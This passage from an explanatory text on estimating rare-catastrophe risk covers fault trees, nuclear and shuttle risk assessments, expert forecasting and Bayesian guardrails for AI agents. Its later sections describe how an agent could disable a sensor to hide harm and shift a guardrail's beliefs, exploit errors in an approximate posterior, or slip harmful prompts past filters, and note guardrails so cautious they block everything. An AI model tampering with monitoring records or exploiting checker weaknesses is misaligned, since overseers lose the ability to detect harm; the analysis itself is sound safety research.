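The published analysis gives no number and relies on three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If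 each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million. But a single mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them, just as a single fault can disable several pieces of backup equipment.

### Fault trees and common-cause failure

An engineer can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by working out how parts could fail together. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works down to the failures of single parts. An OR gate joins failures that are each enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins failures that must all happen. For rare, independent failures with probabilities a and b:

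- OR: a + b, approximately
- AND: a × b

An *event tree* works forwards instead. It starts with an event such as a burst pipe and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. *Probabilistic risk assessment* combines the two kinds of tree. It can estimate the chance of a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen, because single parts fail often enough to have measurable failure rates.

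Suppose the controller causes a catastrophe only if two protective relays both fail, and each relay fails on one action in 10,000. If they fail independently, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, exactly the break-even point. But a fire, a flood or a bad batch of parts could disable both at once, which is a *common-cause failure*. If β is the share of each relay's failures that come from a shared cause, then

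P(both fail) = β × 10⁻⁴ + ((1 − β) × 10⁻⁴)²

With β at 1%, the result is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times the figure for independent relays. A third relay would lower the figure for independent relays to 10⁻¹², but if the shared causes disable all three, the true figure stays at about 10⁻⁶.

Three relays fall below the break-even point only if β is less than 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this requires 30,000 failures of a relay, none of them shared. Each relay fails about 100 times a day, so the test would take 300 days, as long as testing the whole controller. An engineer can test the relays on a bench, where a joint failure harms nobody, but a bench test leaves out shared causes of failure such as fire and flood.

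Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, write that risk assessments do include common causes, usually through a single estimated fraction. They add that analysts simplify in other ways, by dropping combinations of failures below a cut-off probability, studying one reactor at a time, and treating a power station as largely closed off from its surroundings. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation can't account for any dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it, so its results are too low. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

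### Predicted and observed accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a large early assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also treated the risk from tsunamis as negligible, because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest expected wave.

The commission then asked outside experts to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) presented their findings. According to an NRC summary, the group couldn't determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study greatly understated the error bounds. Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, repeated this on American television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear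 Reactors*, and praised the method. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Other reviewers disagreed even about whether the study's estimates were too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. In 1982, a report from the same company found the study's probabilities too low, and an industry institute replied that the company's figures were 30 times too high.

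The study was better at identifying how accidents could happen. It had warned that small coolant leaks were more likely than large ones and that operators might respond badly. A small leak and a poor response by operators both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Near misses also provide useful evidence. The NRC's 1982 review of 19,400 event reports found 169 possible precursors of a severe accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned cables serving several safety systems, ranked second, after Three Mile Island.

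Sornette and colleagues compared later estimates with the worldwide record of reactor accidents up to 2011. Assessments of light-water reactors, the most common type, put the probability of core damage between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Even at the higher rate, only 1 to 1.5 accidents would be expected over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

| Event | Expected at the highest estimated rate | Observed |
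|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The observed numbers depend on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Sornette and colleagues find the gap worrying, but warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents. If the expected number of core-damage accidents were 1.5, three or more would occur 19% of the time. Two large releases are more surprising, because if the expected number were 0.15, two or more would occur only about 1% of the time. Excluding Chernobyl, whose reactor was not a light-water design, leaves one release, and at least one would occur about 14% of the time. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts consider it impossible to assign a risk to a particular plant, because every reactor is unique.

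To get more data, Sornette and colleagues studied 99 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The probability of a loss of at least S dollars was proportional to S^(−0.7). Losses above a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the risk assessments implied. Incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but the share that turned into large losses did not clearly change.

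Farmer's limit line for reactor accidents is based on the rule that an accident ten times as bad should be at most a tenth as frequent. The exponent in this record is 0.7, so an accident ten times as bad is about a fifth as frequent (10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.2), which is too frequent under that rule.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. If the 1 in 100,000 estimate were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

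The flight record supported the engineers, since 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

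Estimates for the main engines alone had a similar spread. An independent consultant put the probability of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000.

The accident began at a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded these rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve.

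By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which includes the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger couldn't have settled the dispute, because even a risk of 1 in 100 per flight leaves a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. But a manager who gave the engineers only a 10% chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the official figure.

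### Experts on events without precedent

Some catastrophes have no parts to test and no record of similar accidents, so people must rely on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is just one of the options. Structured methods try to make these estimates as good as possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol in which experts first make estimates alone and write down their reasons, then discuss their largest disagreements and estimate again. This protocol is a version of the *Delphi method*, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses to judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim about an AI system's safety.

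The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried something similar for global disasters. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 people, made up of experts and *superforecasters*, people with very good records on short-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

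Short-range accuracy has so far done little to show whom to believe about the long range, though some hoped it would. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and views on long-run risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

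Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. But individual forecasters did worse than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The answers may also depend on who takes part and how the question is worded. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to such risks. In a survey of the public, the median probability of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody in the tournament tested this.

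In a smaller Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people, those worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. These figures differ by a factor of about 170, which is more than the factor of 100 between the good and ruinous versions of the controller.

Language models could serve as cheaper experts, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists them as an option beside domain experts and forecasters. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies panels consisting only of language models and explains why their answers are hard to check. A forecast of a future event can eventually be scored against what happened, but an estimate of how often a certain kind of attack succeeds may not be, whether it comes from language models or people, because the outcome of any single attack is compatible with a wide range of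 success rates.

### The dismal theorem

Even if the model is the right kind, its numbers may be wrong. For the trajectory planner described earlier, making the bell curve for a pedestrian's position 50% wider raised the chance of a 3-metre error from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 30,000. If both widths are equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 60,000, and nearly all of it comes from the wider curve.

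Averaging over every plausible width produces a *heavy tail*, in which extreme outcomes become less likely much more slowly than they do under a bell curve. The economist Martin Weitzman built his "dismal theorem" of 2009 on this effect. He asked how much people should give up now to provide one more unit of consumption in a future with an uncertain climate. In a simplified form, the expected value of the extra unit is

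Σ P(c) × c^(−η)

where c is future consumption as a share of today's, and η measures how much more an extra unit is worth to poorer people. With η equal to 2, halving consumption makes the extra unit four times as valuable.

Weitzman showed that this sum can be infinite if people have to learn the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Suppose that, for large z, the probability of consumption falling by a factor of at least 10^z is proportional to z^(−10). A fall with z = 20 is then about 1,000 times less likely than one with z = 10, but it makes the extra unit 10²⁰ times as valuable. Worse and worse outcomes therefore add more and more to the sum. With a bell curve of known width, the probabilities would eventually shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite.

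He didn't conclude that people should spend everything on the climate. The infinity disappears if there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be, but the answer then depends largely on that limit.

The reactor losses have the same problem, but it is milder. A loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely, so each tenfold step in size contributes twice as much to the expected loss as the step before. Raising the largest possible loss from a billion dollars to a trillion would multiply the expected loss by about eight.

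William Nordhaus, who developed one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, but they don't. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions once the danger became clear.

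He seems right that the infinity comes from an assumption about near-zero consumption that no data could test. It also can't arise for the controller, because the harm from its catastrophe is fixed. But Weitzman's more modest point is still valid, because limited data leave the tail uncertain and the average may depend on that tail.

### Choosing with a range

When no single probability is credible, a machine can use a range, which philosophers call an *imprecise probability*. Suppose the controller's assessors agree only that the probability of catastrophe is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Running the controller is then worth between +90 and −900 units per action, and switching it off is worth 0, so the machine still needs a rule for choosing between the two.

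| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case (*maximin*) | −900 if on, 0 if off | Off |
| Smallest possible regret | Up to 900 if on, up to 90 if off | Off |
| Weight w on the worst case | 90 × (1 − w) − 900 × w | On if w is below 1/11 |
| Allow anything that is best somewhere in the range | On is best at 10⁻⁹, off at 10⁻⁷ | No verdict |

Maximin treats the upper end of the range as the true probability. If the true figure is 10⁻⁹, this caution loses 90 units per action, or 90 million a day. The weighted rule amounts to choosing a single probability, since a weight of 1/11 gives the same result as a probability of 10⁻⁸. The permissive rule leaves the decision to a person or a default, which is reasonable for an occasional choice but not for a million a day.

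Unlike CVaR, a range offers some protection when the model estimates the probability of catastrophe as zero, because the range's upper end can still be above zero.

Maximin also has trouble with a series of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an example in 2010. Someone thinks the probability of an event is between 10% and 80%, and receives two offers, one straight after the other. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, so its worst expected value is

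0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −5

The other bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, so its worst expected value is −$7.50. A machine using maximin would reject each bet on its own, although accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. It would accept them if it considered the two together, but planning a million actions together is much harder.

Switching the controller off can be risky too. If an unswitched load could also cause a blackout, with a probability somewhere between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶, maximin would keep the controller running. The decision would depend entirely on the upper ends of the two probability ranges, which usually have the least evidence behind them. One way to support them better is to consider only theories that still fit the data and use the most pessimistic of those.

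## Can a cautious Bayesian estimate bound the true probability of harm?

A guardrail can consider many theories of the world, drop those the data make implausible, and judge each action by the most pessimistic theory that remains. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, under certain assumptions, the probability of harm that this theory assigns is at least as high as the true one. Under those assumptions, a guardrail that blocks every action whose pessimistic estimate exceeds some limit will block every action whose true probability of harm exceeds that limit.

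They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is outnumbered. Always adopting the most alarming forecast is safe, but one member with a baseless theory could then stop the committee from ever acting. The cautious estimate therefore takes account of how well each member's theory fits the data.

### The two bounds

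Each theory τ gives a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every action. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and multiplies it by the probability that the theory gave to the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Scaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data. Below, h(τ) is the probability under theory τ that the action being considered causes harm, and τ* is the true theory.

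Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the largest product P(τ | D) × h(τ). If the true theory has a prior above zero, then once there is enough data,

h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′)

The proof starts from the fact that the true theory's posterior tends to 1 as independent data accumulate, so it eventually exceeds that of every other theory. From then on,

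P(τ* | D) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | D) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*)

The first step holds because the true theory is at least as probable as τ′, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives the result. The proposition doesn't give the amount of data needed, so nobody can tell when the bound starts to hold.

Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independent data, which rarely holds for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it in the list. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

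h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) among the theories kept

The bound holds for every action at every step. The probability 1 − δ applies to the machine's whole lifetime, so the chance that the bound ever fails doesn't grow with the number of actions, even at a million a day.

The proof follows the quantity W = 1 / P(τ* | D), which rises when the data count against the true theory. After another observation z, it becomes

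Σ P(τ | D) × P(z | τ) / [P(τ* | D) × P(z | τ*)]

where the sum runs over all theories. To average this over the possible observations, weight each z by its true probability, P(z | τ*). That cancels the same term in the denominator, and what remains is at most the old W. So W never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. Such a gambler can't have more than a δ chance of ever multiplying the money by 1/δ, because otherwise stopping at that moment would be profitable on average. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as it stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the theory, and the largest h(τ) can't be smaller than h(τ*).

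### Three theories and one action

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability that an action causes harm is 10⁻⁶ under the first, 10⁻⁴ under the second and 0.2 under the third. The posterior-weighted average is about 0.002, and nearly all of it comes from the third theory.

Under Proposition 4.5, the second theory's share is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 0.091, and the third theory's share is 0.01. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and returns 10⁻⁴. With α at 0.004, it keeps all three and returns 0.2. If the designer wants a δ of 0.05 and the true theory had a prior of 0.1, α must be below 0.005, so the guarantee applies only with α at 0.004.

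| Rule | Reported probability of harm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.002 | None |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.2 | After enough independent data |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.05 | 10⁻⁴ | None at δ = 0.05 |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.004 | 0.2 | Holds with 95% probability |

If α is set wrong, the rule meant to be cautious gives an estimate 20 times lower than the plain average, because it drops the only theory that predicts much danger. Even with the right α, the estimate may be far too high. If the first theory is true, 0.2 overstates the risk by a factor of 200,000.

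The bound in Proposition 3.3 can also fail before there is enough data. If the first theory gave a harm probability of 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁶, it would have the largest product (0.009) and the guardrail would report 0.01, which would be 20 times too low if the third theory were true.

The average would still be the right figure for calculating expected harm if the designer trusted every prior. Proposition 4.5 is attractive because it requires only that the true theory's prior wasn't too small. But the 5% chance that the bound fails also counts towards the total risk. That chance could easily exceed the guardrail's risk estimate, as with the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues studied.

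### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the two rules on a *bandit*, a standard test problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms. In this version, the agent knows which of ten features each of the ten arms has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks arms at random but favours those it expects to give higher rewards, and updates its beliefs about the hidden list after every pull.

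If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of a typical episode's best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues meant this to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail, using several limits on the probability of harm. One guardrail uses the true theory, which the others don't have, and so gives a standard of comparison.

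| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low limits; frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Close to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
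| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, but more reward up to a point |

Even the cheating guardrail did badly at a limit of 0.1 because the limit applies to each pull. An agent that took a 10% risk every time would survive 25 pulls only 7% of the time.

The settings that kept the agent safe also stopped it from doing much. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all with the same prior, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees only that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is no guarantee at all when α is above about 0.001. In a separate test, the bound held much more often than guaranteed when α was large, but mostly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, where the guardrail mattered most, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

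The bandit is also an easy case in one respect, because every reward, however small, carries information about the hidden list and so about the chance of an explosion. The agent can learn which arms are dangerous without causing an explosion.

### Theories that differ only about catastrophes

The power-grid controller from earlier doesn't have that advantage. Suppose its guardrail uses two theories with equal priors. They assign catastrophe probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per action and are otherwise identical. A day of a million actions without a catastrophe lowers the second theory's posterior only from 50% to 47.5%. With a δ of 0.05 and an α of 0.02, the guardrail would drop that theory after 39 such days. But until then, its pessimistic estimate is 10⁻⁷, ten times the break-even probability, so it blocks every action and the controller never gets the 39 days of safe operation needed to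 drop the theory.

Indirect evidence could help. Suppose the dangerous theory also predicts that relays overheat in one switching operation in 1,000, while the safe theory predicts one in 2,000. If the safe theory is right, records of about 25,000 operations carried out by people would be enough, on average, to eliminate the dangerous theory.

However, they wouldn't eliminate a third theory that predicts one overheating in 2,000 and a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁷. A designer who wants to be sure of including the true theory needs a very broad set, which will contain theories like this one that match all the ordinary data and still predict disaster. The central difficulty with using the method for rare catastrophes, it seems to me, is that a set broad enough to include the truth may never let the machine act.

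### What the proofs assume

The true theory needs a prior above zero, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of what happens without one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, a typical imbalance between heads and tails is about 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of one false theory over the other. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

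When the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior generally concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. These theories may still be badly wrong about a catastrophe, because an event that almost never happens hardly affects how well they fit. If every theory omits a hazard, as a fault tree could omit the tsunami's effect on several safety systems, even the most pessimistic estimate will not account for it.

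A prior above zero can also be too small to help. Priors often favour simple theories by assigning about 2^(−k) to a theory that takes k bits to describe. A theory of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, would have a prior of 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a δ of 0.05, α would then have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². A guardrail that keeps such improbable theories will probably block almost any action, because at least one of them will predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is to have the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

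The proofs work with any definition of harm as a yes-or-no event. If the definition is in ordinary language, different theories can include different interpretations of it, and the posterior also reflects uncertainty about its meaning. This protects against committing to one wrong reading. But if "damage" might include a scratched bumper, the pessimistic rule will tend to use that reading as long as it remains plausible.

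The guardrail also has to calculate the posterior. In the bandit, that meant updating 1,024 numbers, but a realistic set of theories is far too large for exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the posterior, and they acknowledge that finding the theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. If the network gave the third theory in the earlier example a posterior of 0.003 instead of 0.01, the guardrail would drop it even with α at 0.004, and the reported probability of harm would fall from 0.2 to 10⁻⁴. An agent might also learn to propose actions that exploit such errors.

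### When the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be false. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in how they define harm. One defines it as something bad happening, and the other as the system recording something bad. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative probabilities.

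Suppose that the agent disables a sensor and then causes an accident, which goes unrecorded. The data show no harm, which had a 1% chance under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second. The odds therefore shift by a factor of 99 towards the second theory, that only recorded harm counts. A second unrecorded accident raises the factor to about 10,000. The guardrail could soon drop the theory its designers intended and approve any action whose harm the sensors don't record.

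Proposition 4.5 can't prevent this, because its proof assumes that the true theory generated the data, which is no longer the case after the sensor fails. But before the first failure, a small enough α will very probably keep both theories. If tampering with the record also counts as harm under the intended theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This seems a decent defence against deliberate tampering, but it works only if the guardrail detects that the first attempt is tampering, and it doesn't help when a sensor breaks by itself.

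### Comparing an answer with silence

Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero is developing a related design called Scientist AI. Its core is a *Predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training meant to make the Predictor approximate the posterior without developing goals of its own. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so a web page arguing that the Earth is flat is recorded as the fact that somebody made this argument. The training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer.

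The distinction between facts and claims might help with false records of harm, because a report that nothing went wrong can count as a claim. But direct measurements count as facts, so a sensor that someone has tampered with could still mislead the Predictor.

A guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It then compares the two on a scale of *log-odds*, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

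excess = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

A negative result counts as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold, the system gives no prediction.

On this scale, the excess for small probabilities depends on the ratio between them. Raising the probability of harm from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ gives an excess of 2.3, while going from 1% to 2% gives only 0.7. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds about a million times as much expected harm. The scale is useful for noticing small changes in the risk of a catastrophe, but it is a poor substitute for expected harm.

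The Predictor also has to be accurate enough for such comparisons. The argument that it approaches the posterior concerns the absolute difference between the two probabilities. A Predictor that is always within a millionth of the posterior could still give 10⁻⁹ where the posterior is 10⁻⁷, an error as large as the difference between the good controller and the ruinous one. To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues also replace any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. If the floor were 10⁻⁶, the guardrail couldn't distinguish those two controllers.

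This guardrail uses the Predictor's approximation of the posterior average and does not search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the example with three theories, that average was 0.002, even though one theory gave a probability of 0.2. The designers have to add caution through the threshold and safety margins. The comparison also assumes that silence is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries risk need separate analysis, and an agent needs a safe default action in place of silence. The power-grid controller may not have one, since failing to switch a load can also cause a blackout.

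### What the safety theorem proves

The paper's main theorem is about whether training will produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem limits the probability of this at every stage of training:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous ones within a group. After training, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R in each group, and so at most C × R overall. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

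The whole difficulty is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours Predictors with harmful effects, and R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users, and that 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

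But the assumption matters a lot, for the same reason it did with backup relays. One general blind spot, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause a Predictor to make all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 1,000 had such a blind spot, R would be at least about 0.001 in that example.

A newly initialised Predictor may be an even simpler case. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting all its estimates near 50% helps, because the Predictor would then miss a danger only if training pushed an estimate far down. But their guardrail compares two estimates, and if both are 50%, the excess is zero and the guardrail approves everything. If it were guarding a harmful chatbot, all its mistakes would have this same cause. Training should soon correct this, but R is the largest share in any group, including groups of untrained Predictors, so it could be close to 1 in this use.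 A more detailed version of the theorem, which treats each group separately, would limit the problem to the early stages of training.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim by searching for dangerous Predictors with similar training scores. Finding many would refute a small R, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it. If 1,000 Predictors chosen at random from one group included no dangerous ones, the rule of three would only show that less than about 0.3% of that group is dangerous.

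The paper explicitly leaves several questions open. It measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth, so it doesn't show that the available data reveal the relevant hazards. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Finally, it assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. That assumption can fail because many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of ten answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would let all of them through, but together they could raise the odds of harm by a factor of about 55.

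Even choosing H is hard. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably by itself solve AI alignment.

These gaps are large, and the first is the most serious for rare catastrophes. The theorem addresses the worry that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger, but it can't help when an honest Predictor's data contain no evidence of the danger.

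### Harm that no filter can recognise

A guardrail with good theories may still lack the computing power to apply them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that check a language model's inputs or outputs without access to its internal workings. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish from ordinary ones.

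They prove a similar result for outputs. For any language model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This result holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. It requires a kind of harm that is very hard to calculate, so it might apply to a complicated business plan whose consequences nobody can work out in advance, but not to a command that plainly deletes a database.

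Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI safe, and they apply this to Scientist AI. They argue that a guardrail weaker than the system it checks could miss harmful prompts, and that if the guardrail is just as capable, there seems to be little reason to use the untrusted system. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, that some deliberately contrived models defeat every efficient filter. The theorems don't show that any existing model is one of them. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned out to matter, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. There could still be a reason to use an untrusted agent with an equally capable guardrail, because the guardrail only answers questions and something else has to act.

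The theorems also assume that a filter lets most harmless material through, so they don't contradict the bound in Proposition 4.5. A sufficiently pessimistic guardrail can always block whatever it can't classify. Suppose one in ten million of the power-grid controller's actions is catastrophic and looks exactly like the rest. The guardrail has to allow all ten million or block all of them. The pessimistic guardrail correctly blocks them, giving up a billion units of benefit to avoid a loss of ten billion, but this leaves the controller unable to do anything.

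## What happens when a machine chooses by its own estimates?

A less cautious guardrail would let some of those actions through, and the machine would then have to choose among them. If it compares many actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated probability of harm, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this kind of error arises even when every estimate is right on average.

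Suppose three investments all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an investor who chooses the investment with the highest estimate will get, on average, 0.85 less than that estimate. With 30 investments, the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

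The effect shrinks when the options really differ, but slowly. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest of three estimates belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction put down to an error in their simulation.)

### A thousand actions that are all too dangerous

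Suppose the power-grid controller from earlier can switch a load in 1,000 ways, each worth 100 units. Each way has a true catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁶, 100 times the break-even probability of 10⁻⁸, so the controller should reject them all. Its estimates follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of them fall between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

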